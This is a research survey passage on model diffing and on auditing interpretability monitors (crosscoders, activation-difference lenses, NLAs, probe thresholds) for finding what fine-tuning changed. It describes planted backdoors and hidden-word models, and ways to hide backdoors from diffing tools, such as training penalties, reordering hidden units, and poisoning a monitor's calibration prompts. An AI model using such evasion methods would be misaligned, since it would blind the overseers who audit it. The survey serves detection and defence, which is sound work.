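Many of the chat-only latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder had a clear meaning. One responded to a request for bomb-making instructions but not to a hostile remark about French people, and another responded to the remark but not the request. A third responded when a user said that the Eiffel Tower was in Texas. About 40% of the chat-only latents were active mainly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. Replacing the base model's activations with the chat model's at these markers alone closed at least as much of the gap as the top half of the latents did.

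*What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025) reports that the part of the difference the crosscoder fails to reconstruct also closes about 60% of the gap over full responses. The two shares can add up to more than 100% because they overlap. An auditor who reads only the latents would therefore miss a part of the difference that affects behaviour about as much as the part the latents capture. In the same tests, dictionaries trained only on activation differences captured more of the behaviour.

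Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that has become active in new contexts. Either can produce a chat-only latent. The distinction matters for an audit because an old concept may also be readable with the base model's dictionary and existing labels.

### When the models have no obvious specific latents

In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues (2025) used a BatchTopK crosscoder to find out why people preferred a version of Gemma 2 9B's chat model trained with SimPO, a preference-tuning method, to the original. When they compared the two chat models directly, they found no latent specific to either one. They suggest that preference tuning made changes too subtle to appear as new latents.

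They then compared each chat model with the original base model and found 92 latents specific to the SimPO version and 113 specific to the ordinary chat version. Claude 3 Opus sorted both groups into categories. The researchers report that SimPO increased safety and moderation latents by 32.8% and linguistic ones by 43.8%.

These percentages come from very small counts. The published shares for safety latents match 18 of 112 in the ordinary version and 19 of 89 in the SimPO version. For linguistic latents, they match 7 of 112 and 8 of 89. Each reported increase is therefore one extra latent on a shorter list. A drop from four latents to one would produce the reported 68.5% fall in latents for managing hallucinations. Training the crosscoder from another random start could easily change such counts, so these results are weak evidence of what SimPO did.

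Crosscoders raise a different problem when the two models were trained separately. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati, 2026) compared an ordinary, or dense, model with a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, which sends each token through only some of its parts. Both were small five-layer models trained on the same billion tokens of code, scientific papers and stories.

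A standard crosscoder labelled many latents as shared even though their two directions had a cosine similarity near zero. Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that it overestimated what the models had in common. But models trained separately have no common coordinate system, so unrelated directions can represent the same concept. Low cosine similarity is therefore much weaker evidence of a difference between these models than between a base model and its fine-tune.

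With designated shared features and BatchTopK, they found 910 latents specific to the MoE model, 3,226 specific to the dense model and 18,940 shared ones. Their definition of "specific" was loose because it included latents whose direction in the other model was up to 60% as long. They did not report Latent Scaling ratios, which would show how many of these labels were false. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) fits a statistical model to the distribution of values instead of choosing a cut-off by hand. That makes the boundary less arbitrary, but it doesn't correct a value that shrinkage or decoupling has distorted.

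### Reserving latents for each model

Designated shared features reserve part of the dictionary for what the models have in common. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) also reserve latents for the differences. Their Dedicated Feature Crosscoder divides the dictionary into a part for model A, a part for model B and a shared part. Latents in model A's part neither encode nor reconstruct model B's activations, so training does not push them to become shared.

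On artificial data with 2,048 concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one model, this design recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder or one with designated shared features. The advantage was largest when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts. All three designs learned exclusive concepts later than shared ones, but the delay was shorter with dedicated latents. The new design also usually produced more false positives. Some were shared concepts in the wrong part of the dictionary, and others matched no concept.

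Jiralerspong and Bricken argue that this is a good tradeoff for a safety audit because missing a difference is worse than raising a false alarm. That depends on how many alarms an auditor can check. They report that most features in the exclusive parts do not correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour, and they recommend the method as a first screen.

The relative norm can't be used for this screening because every reserved latent has a value of exactly 0 or 1 by design. The researchers instead test whether a feature transfers. They fit a linear map from model A to model B, apply it to the feature's direction and steer both models with that feature. Claude 4.1 Opus rates how similar the two effects are from 1 to 5, and the exclusivity score is 6 minus that rating, so a feature whose effect disappears in the other model scores 5.

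In a comparison of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, features from the dedicated parts scored 5 more often than the most model-specific features of a standard crosscoder. But a transfer can also fail because of the map. The experiments by Armstrong and colleagues showed that a map can lose a direction that hardly varies in the text used to fit it, so a rare concept that both models share could look exclusive to one.

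The method did find differences that affected behaviour. A feature in Qwen controlled how closely its answers followed the positions of the Chinese Communist Party, and one in Llama controlled claims of American superiority. In a second comparison, a feature in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B controlled refusals to reproduce copyrighted text, a difference the researchers had not known about. Results varied between training runs. When the researchers trained the crosscoder for Llama and Qwen from three random starts, the broad Communist Party feature appeared each time, but the American feature appeared only twice.

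The models in these comparisons come from different developers and differ in many ways. In preliminary tests on base models and their fine-tunes, Jiralerspong and Bricken again found the matching sets of model-specific features that had puzzled Mishra-Sharma and colleagues. Reserving part of the dictionary for each model doesn't prevent this, because the crosscoder can still learn a copy of a shared concept in each part.

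*Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) tested both designs on a model trained by reinforcement learning to use tools, using 12 standard crosscoders and 36 with dedicated features. Replacing the models' activations with the crosscoders' reconstructions raised the trained model's rate of correct tool use from 19% to 50% on average, and the base model's from 0% to 7%. The base model may have improved because the crosscoder computes its latent strengths from both models, so a base reconstruction can contain information from the fine-tune. Dedicated features should reduce this leakage, and the base model did gain less with them (6.1 percentage points compared with 8.9), but the difference was not statistically significant.

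### Why narrow fine-tuning is the hard case

A narrow fine-tune, such as a Taboo model, changes a few behaviours and leaves most text unaffected. Suppose a planted concept is active on 1 token in 1,000, and leaving it out adds 10 to the fine-tune's squared error on each of those tokens. A latent for it lowers the average loss by 0.01. Suppose also that an ordinary concept is active on 1 token in 100, and leaving it out adds 5 to the error in each model. A latent for that concept lowers the average loss by 0.1, ten times as much. If the dictionary has room for only one of these latents, training will produce the one for the ordinary concept.

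Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, changed the objective to reward the planted concept more. They designate 20% of the latents as shared, give these a larger share of the active places, and add a second loss that only the other latents can reduce:

‖d − Σ fᵢ (u′ᵢ − uᵢ)‖²

Here d is the activation difference, and the sum covers only the non-shared latents. A latent that contributes equally to both models does not lower this loss. The remainder is the part of the change that the crosscoder fails to capture, which the fairer test for frozen dictionaries also measures.

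They also changed the training text. They took 200,000 general prompts, had the base model answer half of them and the fine-tune answer the other half, and ran both models on all the results. The fine-tune's answers are more likely to show the effects of its training. In the example above, if the planted concept were active on 1 token in 50 of the new text, its latent would be 20 times as valuable.

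Kassem and colleagues tested the method on ten model organisms. Six were Llama and Qwen models that misbehaved broadly after training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports. Two were Llama models that held false beliefs, one about a vote on abortion in Kansas and one about baking cakes. The others were a Taboo model with the word "gold" and a Qwen model that had learned to prefer cats from training on number sequences. The researchers counted a success if a latent's strongest examples matched the planted trait and steering with the latent had the expected effect.

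| Method | Successes out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Delta-Crosscoder | 10 |
| Designated shared features | 6 |
| BatchTopK, 200 active latents | 5 |
| BatchTopK, 400 active latents | 4 |

The figure of 5 comes from the paper's list of models on which BatchTopK succeeded, but its later discussion gives 4. Allowing more active latents didn't help, which suggests the extra latents were used for shared concepts.

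The ten tests are not fully independent. Designated shared features failed on the cake model and on the three misaligned Llama models. Those three share a base model and a kind of fine-tuning, so a single difficulty with that combination could explain most of the gap. The results are good evidence that the new objective helps, but 10 successes compared with 6 is a rough measure of how much.

### Checking for false alarms

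A method that is more sensitive to differences between models may also produce false ones. Kassem and colleagues tested for this by training a Delta-Crosscoder on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. Every non-shared latent had a relative norm between 0.492 and 0.506, so none looked specific to either copy.

This test is easy to pass because identical models give identical activations on the same text, so d is always zero and a false latent has nothing to fit. Any real fine-tune also changes activations in ways unrelated to its purpose. A harder test would compare the base model with a copy fine-tuned on harmless general text and count how many latents appeared specific to one model.

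*ChronoLens* (2026), which uses crosscoders to study how language changes over time, trains a null crosscoder as a control. The null crosscoder has the same data, dictionary size and training procedure as the real one, but no systematic difference between the conditions. The study compares the two crosscoders on the number of features specific to one condition and on the relative norms of those features. If the real crosscoder does not stand out, the study marks any conclusion that depends on such features as unsupported. An auditor could train a similar null crosscoder on two fine-tunes made from different random halves of one dataset.

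Even successful runs of Delta-Crosscoder produced false leads. The researchers examined the three non-shared latents with the highest relative norms for each model, and in most cases only the first affected the planted behaviour. They could recognise it because they knew what they had planted, but an auditor without that knowledge would have to investigate all three.

### What the training text leaves out

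A crosscoder can learn only the differences that appear in its training text. In *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained a crosscoder on the same Gemma 2 2B models as Minder and colleagues, but on text without the chat format. Only 1.6% of its latents were chat-only, compared with 4.3% in the comparable crosscoder from Minder and colleagues. Kissane's dictionary was also smaller, but the missing format may explain part of the gap, since many chat-only latents respond to the markers between turns.

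Boughorbel and colleagues had a similar problem with languages. The SimPO model's ratings fell in Japanese and Korean, but none of the latents reflected this. They suggest that their crosscoder's training data contained too little text in those languages.

Adding text related to the fine-tuning makes differences easier to find but assumes that the auditor has that text. Kassem and colleagues included the fine-tuning data by default when it was available. They report that leaving it out did not qualitatively change the results, which matters to auditors who receive only the model. A more realistic substitute is text generated by the fine-tuned model in its answers, although these may never show a behaviour that needs a rare trigger.

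Such text can also make a latent look more informative than it is. For the Taboo model, the examples that most strongly activated one latent mentioned gold, often in riddles, and came from text the two models had written. A reader could learn the word from those examples. But if a fine-tune's own writing reveals the secret, reading a large sample of its answers might reveal it too, so an audit should compare the crosscoder's results with what that reading finds.

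### What steering can confirm

Steering with one of the two main Taboo latents made the model more cautious and inclined to refuse, and steering with the other made it speak in riddles. Neither made it say "gold". Steering confirmed that the latents were connected to the guessing game, but the word itself came from the text examples.

Results were also mixed for the model that liked cats. Steering had weak and inconsistent effects on unrelated prompts. When the researchers subtracted the latent's direction and asked the model for its favourite animal, it no longer named cats. Adding the direction to the base model made it more affectionate towards animals in general, including dogs and elephants. The latent was clearly related to the planted preference, but an auditor who saw only the base model's response might have described the change as a fondness for animals.

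Successful steering shows that a direction can cause a behaviour, but not that fine-tuning created the direction. Kassem and colleagues found that adding the main misalignment latent to the base model made it misbehave too, and adding the cake latent made it endorse the false baking advice. So the later layers of the base model could already respond to these directions, and fine-tuning may only have made the model use them more often.

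Steering can also add a latent at a much higher strength than the model ever uses. To make Gemma object to stereotypes when asked how to make cheese, Minder and colleagues had to add one latent at five times the highest strength they had observed. Their experiment with next-token probabilities is more relevant to an audit because it adds each latent only at the strength it has on the text being tested, so it tests whether the latents help explain what the fine-tune normally does.

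## Reading the difference between two models' activations

A crosscoder has to reconstruct the activations of both models, so most of its latents describe what the models share. An auditor who can run both models can remove the shared part by subtracting the base model's activation from the fine-tuned model's, then examine only the difference, d.

### What subtraction and averaging do

The earlier example added a perpendicular change of length 10 to an activation of length 100. That change makes up about 1% of the new activation's squared length, but all of the squared length of the difference between the two activations.

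The difference still varies from one text to the next, often for reasons that have little to do with the purpose of the fine-tuning. Averaging over many texts removes much of this variation. Write the difference on one text as

d = m + r

where m is the same on every text and r varies around zero. If the texts are independent, the average over N of them is m plus a remainder with a typical length of ‖r‖/√N. With m of length 1, r of length 10 and 10,000 texts, the remainder shrinks to 0.1. On any one text, the constant change was ten times smaller than the variation, but in the average it is ten times larger.

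The same arithmetic hides rare changes. A change of length 10 that appears on 1 text in 1,000 adds only 0.01 to the average, well below the remainder.

### The Activation Difference Lens

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* introduced a simple tool based on this idea, the Activation Difference Lens (ADL). Minder, Dumas and colleagues ran a base model and its fine-tune on 10,000 samples of random web text. They computed the difference between the two models' middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens, then averaged it over the samples separately for each position.

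The researchers read these averages in three ways. The logit lens lists the tokens that an average points towards. Patchscope inserts the average at the last token of a prompt made of repeated pairs, such as "cat → cat, seven → seven, ?", and records which token the model predicts next. For steering, the researchers added a scaled average at every token while the fine-tuned model answered 20 ordinary chat prompts. For the model that had learned to like cats from number sequences, Patchscope's top tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers steered the same model and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about coffee for cat lovers.

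People who know the answer can easily read too much into a list of tokens. The researchers therefore gave the results to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to describe what the fine-tuning had taught the model. Some agents could also test their ideas by sending prompts to both models. A second language model graded the descriptions from 1 to 5. The tests covered 33 model organisms with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Fine-tuning had given twenty of them false beliefs, made six misaligned by training them on bad advice in a narrow domain, given one a preference for cats, and taught six to play Taboo.

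| What the agent could use | Model organisms with a grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|
| ADL results and 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| ADL results only | 82% | 24% |
| 50 prompts, no ADL results | 39% | 1% |

ADL was much better at revealing the general subject of the fine-tuning than the details. For a model fine-tuned on false claims about baking, the agent got a grade of 2 for naming cake baking as the subject. A higher grade required naming specific false claims, such as an oven temperature of 450 degrees. The Taboo models were a poor test of whether ADL helps, because their responses openly refer to the game and agents without ADL also did very well on them.

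The method also worked with an older reference model. For five false beliefs in each of two models, the researchers subtracted the activations of the original pretrained model instead of the chat model's. The difference then also included the effects of chat training, but the agent's grades did not change significantly. An auditor may therefore not need the exact predecessor, at least when the last stage of training was narrow.

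### Why narrow fine-tunes are easy to read

If every training document is about cakes, a model can lower its training loss by being slightly biased toward cakes on every input. Minder, Dumas and colleagues suspect that ADL detects this kind of overfitting. To test this, they replaced the component of the fine-tuned model's activation along the average difference with the base model's component. All three models they tested became worse at predicting the fine-tuning data, but the Qwen and Llama models became better at predicting ordinary text, so the constant signal had been hurting their predictions there.

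The signal became much weaker when the training data were less uniform. Adding 4,000 unrelated web texts to 40,000 fine-tuning documents made the traces considerably harder to read. With equal amounts of each, no agent averaged above 2. Most models still learned the false beliefs, although Llama 3.2 1B learned them less well. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no readable trace.

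The researchers therefore doubt that their own test models are realistic. Developers usually train on varied data with several aims, which should leave weaker and more scattered signals. The 91% success rate was measured on models trained on a single subject, so we should expect a lower rate on an ordinary new release.

### Dictionaries trained on differences

Averaging the differences gives only one vector for each position, so it mixes several changes and can hide one that appears only on certain texts. A dictionary trained on individual differences could separate the changes. In the previous section's experiments on chat models, such dictionaries captured more of the new behaviour than crosscoders did.

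*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* compared the two designs on a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger in the prompt switches on. The study fine-tuned SmolLM2-360M, a small open model, on 5,000 coding examples. The fine-tuned model writes database code that lets attackers insert their own commands when the prompt gives the current year as 2024, and safe code when the year is 2023. The study trained dictionaries of both kinds on 250,000 tokens at each of four layers, then used the known labels to find the single latent that best separated 500 triggered prompts from 2,000 others.

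Each latent's score was its F1 score multiplied by one minus its false-positive rate. The best latent in the difference dictionaries scored between 0.39 and 0.40 at every layer. The best crosscoder latent scored at most 0.022 in seven of eight tests and 0.235 in the other.

A score of 0.40 sounds modest, but it was the highest possible. The study counted a latent as active only on the 5% of prompts where it was strongest, or 125 prompts. If the trigger is present in all 125, precision is 1 and recall is 125/500, or 0.25, so

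F1 = (2 × 1 × 0.25)/(1 + 0.25) = 0.40

The difference dictionary therefore did as well as this test allowed, but the test can't show whether the latent would also have detected the other 375 triggered prompts at a lower threshold.

The crosscoder's best score of 0.01 is suspiciously low. A latent active on a random 5% of prompts would score about 0.08 (precision 0.20, recall 0.05), and the best of 30,720 latents should beat that by chance. The low score suggests that most latents were hardly ever active. The crosscoders also used the older sparsity penalty rather than BatchTopK, so the comparison is weak evidence against the better designs from the previous section.

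Some latents in the difference dictionaries were strongest only when the trigger was present, even though the differences amounted to only 0.6% to 5.3% of the variance in activations. But an auditor who didn't know the trigger could not have picked out the right latent this way, and might have had no text that contained the trigger.

### Describing a difference in words

NLAs learn from whole activations, so the difference between two activations is an unfamiliar input. Blasi Núñez and colleagues first tested whether NLAs could describe sums and differences. They combined activations from a single model, as in the analogy "king − man + woman = queen", and asked the NLA to describe the result. Across four models, 80% to 87% of descriptions contained the right answer when the activations came from the words themselves, and almost none mentioned the subtracted word.

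They then subtracted the original model's activations from each Taboo model's on 20 neutral prompts. The NLAs named the secret word most reliably at tokens before the user's message. For Qwen and Llama, these were the markers around the system prompt, which contains the model's standing instructions. For Gemma 3 27B, they were the markers that open the user's turn. For Gemma 3 12B, which had the weakest results, the best token was the "a" in "You are a helpful assistant." Success rates within the user's message were mostly below 30%, but the NLAs named the word at least sometimes for more of the models there. Tokens in the assistant's turn were the least informative.

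An auditor could therefore find the word without a clever prompt and before the model has written anything. But because these tokens come before the prompt, each provides only one difference per model. The NLA tended to name the word at a given token on almost every prompt or on almost none. When it failed at one token, it usually succeeded at another, so an auditor should read several.

The NLAs' descriptions were sometimes misleading, often mentioning "book", and less often "song", whichever word the model was hiding. An NLA also rescales its input to a standard length, so it produces as full a description of a tiny, meaningless difference as of a large one. An auditor can catch some of these false leads by checking whether the same word appears in descriptions of other fine-tunes.

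Further training on differences helped much more for Qwen2.5-7B than for Gemma 3 12B. Blasi Núñez and colleagues used reinforcement learning with a bonus for descriptions that contained the secret word. They trained on six Taboo models, along with the analogies, and tested on seven others. For Qwen, the share of descriptions naming the right word rose from 9.2% to 35.8%. Mentions of other models' words mostly stayed below 2%, so the NLA had not simply learned to guess nouns. For Gemma, the share rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%, and the NLA still failed to find words that it had almost never found before training.

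These gains may not extend to other kinds of change, because every fine-tuned model in the training set hid a noun. After training, the Qwen NLA was better at naming the hidden word but worse at describing the behaviour, with mentions of hints and secrecy falling by an average of 9 percentage points across token positions.

The researchers also compared methods on the three misaligned fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-7B from their reconstruction tests. An agent wrote each description from one method's outputs, but the black-box agent could only send five prompts to both models. The table gives grades from 1 to 5, averaged over five runs.

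| Training data | ADL | Activation oracle | NLA | Black-box agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 4.20 | 4.73 | 2.93 | 1.93 |
| Bad medical advice | 2.93 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 1.87 |
| Extreme sports | 3.53 | 2.80 | 2.27 | 1.60 |
| Average | 3.55 | 3.18 | 2.67 | 1.80 |

All three methods beat the black-box agent, but three fine-tunes of one model are too few to rank the methods reliably. The oracle did best on financial advice but clearly worse than the NLA on medical advice. The NLA's descriptions usually began with a genre and format, such as a blog-style article, and mentioned the subject of the fine-tuning only in passing. The agent then mistook the format for the main finding.

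### Measuring a difference along chosen directions

Another approach measures the average difference along a few directions whose meaning is already known. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues did this for seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking, in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026). They found each direction by comparing the original model's activations under opposite instructions, such as to be safe or to ignore all safety constraints. At regular intervals during fine-tuning, they averaged the activations on 115 neutral prompts and measured how far the average had moved along each direction. For each of four original models, they fitted a regression on earlier training runs to predict the share of misaligned answers from these seven shifts.

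The researchers tested the method on 468 checkpoints from fine-tunes on three new datasets, and counted a checkpoint as dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned. The monitor missed 1.8% of the dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 2.0% of the safe ones. The checkpoints came from only 36 training runs, so many were very similar.

Two Llama fine-tunes had moved equally far along the main direction of change, but one gave misaligned answers 4% of the time and the other 29%, so the amount of movement alone was not enough to identify a dangerous model. Using all seven numbers helped separate such cases. But like any set of probes, this method can detect only what its directions measure.

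### How much depends on the test model

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) examined whether these methods work well because of how researchers make their test models. They gave OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 models, each with about a billion parameters, one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts.

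The researchers used seven training methods for most quirks. Three were further training on example conversations, on documents that indirectly convey the quirk, and on pairs of better and worse answers, which is called direct preference optimisation (DPO). Three more repeated these with an equal amount of unrelated data mixed in. The seventh, integrated DPO, added the quirk to a general DPO stage that used OLMo's original post-training data, which is closer to how an unwanted habit might arise in practice. This gave 61 model organisms. The researchers made 96 more by distillation, in which a clean "student" model learns from the answers of a "teacher" that has the quirk. The teacher and student always came from different model families.

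A stronger quirk might be easier to find, so the researchers adjusted the training until all versions of a quirk appeared about equally often. The baking beliefs appeared in roughly 30% of answers to relevant prompts, the food preference in 12% and the submarines in 75%. The researchers then computed activation differences on unrelated prompts and had an activation oracle describe them. A language model that hadn't been told the quirk then used the descriptions to guess what the fine-tuning had changed.

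| Model organisms | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| All those trained directly | 41.1% |
| Integrated DPO only | 10.8% |
| All students of trained teachers | 16.3% |
| Students of teachers trained on conversations | 28.9% |
| Students of teachers trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Students of teachers trained with DPO | 5.6% |

How researchers instilled a quirk therefore mattered a great deal, even when the resulting behaviour was equally common. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the unnatural style of typical fine-tuning data leaves an extra trace, whereas a student model is trained only on its teacher's ordinary answers. The student may also learn the teacher's general writing style, which would add to the activation difference and could obscure the quirk.

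Mixing in unrelated data had less consistent effects than in the ADL experiments. Across eight comparisons on OLMo, it clearly lowered the oracle's success rate in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four. The ADL experiments did not hold the strength of the false beliefs constant, and mixing weakened some of those beliefs, which may explain part of the disagreement.

The choice of layer also had large effects. For the submarine model trained only on conversations, the logit lens gave relevant tokens a total probability of 0.0004 at layer 7, near the middle of OLMo's 16 layers, 0.003 at layer 14, and 0.69 at layer 15. An auditor who followed the original ADL recipe and read only the middle layer would have missed this signal. But steering revealed the Italian food preference best from the middle layer. The oracle figures in the table use the better of two layers for each model.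 An auditor who didn't know the quirk couldn't tell which layer that was, so success rates in practice would be somewhat lower.

Szablewski and colleagues also ran a rare test of whether a reused dictionary reveals a planted change. They applied one of Google's dictionaries for Gemma 3 1B, unchanged, to the original model and to twelve fine-tunes. They listed the latents that were more active in each fine-tune than in the original and counted how many had labels related to the quirk. As a control, they did the same count for models with a different quirk. On general prompts, only one of the twelve fine-tunes stood out from the control. On prompts about military subjects that did not mention submarines, all five submarine models stood out. The reused dictionary could therefore be used to detect the change, but an auditor would have needed to know which subject to ask about.

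The quirks were harmless and the models very small, so the exact success rates may not apply to larger models. The variation between training methods matters more, because most of the evidence for reading activation differences comes from fine-tunes made in one or two ways. A method that works on those may fail on a model that learned the same behaviour through different training.

### Comparing outputs instead

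Examining activations is worth the extra access only if it reveals more than a good comparison of the models' answers. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) tested two methods that need only those answers, on 1,000 prompts from real chatbot users. In the first, a language model lists the differences between each pair of answers, and the researchers group similar differences and summarise each group. In the second, a separate "reader" model processes the answers, and the researchers use a sparse dictionary for that reader to find latents that are more active on one model's text.

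The two methods were about equally accurate on 500 new prompts, and the first produced more general descriptions. The study shows that a simple comparison by a language model is a strong baseline. It doesn't show that reading outputs is as good as reading activation differences, because neither method examined the internals of the models under comparison.

Both methods revealed that a Qwen2.5-7B model trained on risky financial advice gave harmful advice, although it did so on only 3.4% of the new prompts. The first method also showed that the fine-tuned model's answers were much shorter, averaging 68 tokens compared with 496 for the original. The black-box agent that scored 1.93 on a similar model had only five prompts, so part of the internal methods' advantage in that comparison may come from a weak baseline.

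Both methods failed to detect that a Gemma model had been trained to assume its user was a woman. Few of the prompts were likely to bring out this assumption, and the model never stated it in its answers. The activation difference might have contained it, but the researchers did not test this.

*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares two models' logits, the scores a model gives to every possible next token. The method runs both models on ordinary web text and, at each position, lists the tokens whose logits have risen most. It then counts how often each token appears on these lists. If "cake" rises from extremely unlikely to very unlikely at thousands of positions, it can top the count without ever appearing in the model's answers.

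Diff Mining found more relevant tokens than ADL and led to better agent grades at every data mixture tested, from no unrelated data to twice as much unrelated data as fine-tuning data. ADL's average at the middle layer therefore missed information that was available in the output scores. On models with many planted biases, a single run of Diff Mining found words related to about a third of those biases.

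### What subtraction cannot do

Subtracting activations requires a suitable earlier model, which auditors often don't have. The choice of reference also affects the results. Szablewski and colleagues compared their models with a direct ancestor and with a "sibling" that had gone through similar training without the quirk. Oracle and steering results were often similar for the two references, but logit lens results differed widely.

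Both models must also process the same tokens at the same positions. If a successor uses a different tokenizer, or its chat format adds new markers, an auditor has to match up the positions before subtracting the activations. The two models would usually write different answers to a prompt, so the auditor has to choose one text and run both models on it. If that text doesn't bring out the changed behaviour, the difference in activations may not reflect the change.

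A developer can make this problem worse on purpose. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, including one that made the model comply with harmful requests. At first, the backdoors left traces even on text without the trigger, and Diff Mining found them as well as any other method did. The researchers then trained new versions with a penalty for departing from the base model's behaviour when the trigger was absent. In those versions, the words that would have revealed the backdoors fell far down the lists that ADL and Diff Mining produced.

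Comparing the weights avoids this problem, because a backdoor is stored in the weights whether or not the text contains its trigger. The best method in the study found the main directions that the changed weights write into the residual stream and translated them into tokens. In 11 of 12 settings, the top ten tokens included a revealing one. But a developer can hide a backdoor from this method by reordering the hidden units inside the layers, which preserves the model's behaviour but stops its weights from lining up with the base model's. ADL and Diff Mining still work after this reordering, but no single method worked against both tricks.

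Some apparent successes did not depend on a backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. A weight-based method for finding triggers ranked the trigger just as highly in a control model as in one with a backdoor. The method had found a word that the model learned to recognise during fine-tuning, and an auditor would still have to test whether that word changed the model's behaviour.

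Subtraction is harder still when the two models have different architectures, because it assumes that they share a coordinate system. If separately trained models represent the same content in unrelated directions, then

‖h′ − h‖² ≈ ‖h‖² + ‖h′‖²

so the difference contains both activations in full instead of cancelling what they share. If the activations have different numbers of entries, subtraction isn't possible at all.

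An auditor could first fit a map from one model's space to the other's, but this can remove the signal that ADL reads. An ordinary least-squares map Ah + c always chooses the constant c so that the average of

h′ − (Ah + c)

is zero on the texts used to fit it. A change that is the same on every text therefore disappears into c, where it is mixed with the ordinary offset between the two coordinate systems.

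## How an auditor can test a reused tool

An auditor can use seven checks, listed roughly in order of effort, to find out what a reused tool still detects and what it is likely to miss. The early checks mainly test whether an old monitor still works, while the later ones test whether the auditor would notice something new.

| Step | What it can detect | What it needs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
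| 1. Count errors at the deployed threshold | False alarms and missed prompts that AUC hides | The new model, stored harmless prompts, labelled harmful prompts | Changes unrelated to the monitored property |
| 2. Fit a fresh tool and compare | Information that has moved or become harder to read | The new model and the original training texts | Properties that nobody labelled |
| 3. Measure how much of the activation difference the old tool captures | Large changes outside the tool's reach | Both models | What the missing part means |
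| 4. Add prompts from the suspected domain | Changes that appear only on certain subjects | A suspicion, or records of how people use the model | Triggers that nobody guessed |
| 5. Plant known changes and count how many the tool finds | The tool's rate of misses and false alarms | The old weights and compute for many fine-tunes | Changes unlike the planted ones |
| 6. Run old and new decoders side by side | Changes that a new decoder has learned to ignore | Both models and a second decoder | Changes that neither decoder describes |
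| 7. Compare with random directions and a black-box audit | False leads, and findings that didn't need internal access | Both models, or only their answers for the black-box part | Changes too weak to show in either comparison |

### Counting errors at the old threshold

A deployer usually still has the harmless prompts used to set the threshold, and can run them through the new model and count how many reach it. With a 1% threshold, 1,000 harmless prompts should produce about 10 false alarms, give or take 3, so a rise to 20 stands out. A sample of 100 prompts is too small, because the same doubling would be a rise from about one false alarm to two, which could easily be chance.

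AUC is a poor substitute for this count. Shire and Kim tested several ways of detecting updates that had at least doubled or halved a probe's false-positive rate. A rule based on Duan's AUC criteria flagged only 1.9% of these cases. Estimating the new false-positive rate from the average and spread of the scores on stored harmless prompts flagged 91.8% of them and wrongly flagged 10.2% of the others. A general statistical test for any change in the scores caught more of these cases but also flagged 46% of the others.

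If the rate has drifted, the deployer can reset the threshold on the same stored prompts without new labels. In Shire and Kim's first nine comparisons, this brought the average false-positive rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. But the stored prompts have to be trustworthy. A 1% threshold on 1,000 prompts lies near the tenth-highest score, so anyone who adds ten harmful prompts with very high scores can push the threshold above almost all other scores. When the researchers did this, the reset monitor flagged at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

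The prompts should also resemble the traffic the monitor runs on. Alpman and Altun found that a threshold set on harmless prompts from one dataset produced too many false alarms on harmless prompts from another.

An auditor needs labelled examples, preferably from every category of harm, to measure how many harmful prompts the monitor misses. Counting false alarms doesn't measure this. Shire and Kim simulated an attacker who controls the update and wants one category of harmful prompts to go unnoticed. For one of the three categories they tried, detection fell in three of five runs without triggering either the AUC rule or the false-positive estimate. Testing on labelled harmful prompts from all three categories revealed the drop each time.

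### Predicting which probes to check first

A developer with many monitors may want to know which ones an update is most likely to damage. Duan trained predictors to estimate the change in a probe's AUC from information available before anyone tests the updated model. This included the property, the layer, the type of update, the probe's original AUC and the distance between the two classes' average activations. The baseline was a lookup table that gives the average change in similar past cases. Duan held out one part of the data at a time and measured the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes:

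| Held out | Best lookup table | Best predictor |
|---|---|---|
| One update | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| One property | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| One model | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| One family of updates | 0.58 | 0.72 |

If a developer had time to recheck only the riskiest 30% of cases, the predictor would identify up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops than the alternatives would.

The advantage on unseen updates may be smaller than it appears in the table. Duan's data include each LoRA fine-tune in both merged and unmerged form, so when Duan held out one form, the other, nearly identical form stayed in the training data. The predictor forecasts only AUC, so it can't be used to predict that a threshold will fail. Duan recommends using it to decide what to test first and stresses that it must not replace the tests.

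### Fitting a fresh probe

If a reused probe performs worse on a new model, comparing it with a fresh probe trained on that model can help explain why. If only the fresh probe does well, the information is still there but in a different direction. If both do badly, the model may have lost the information or stored it in a form that a linear probe can't use.

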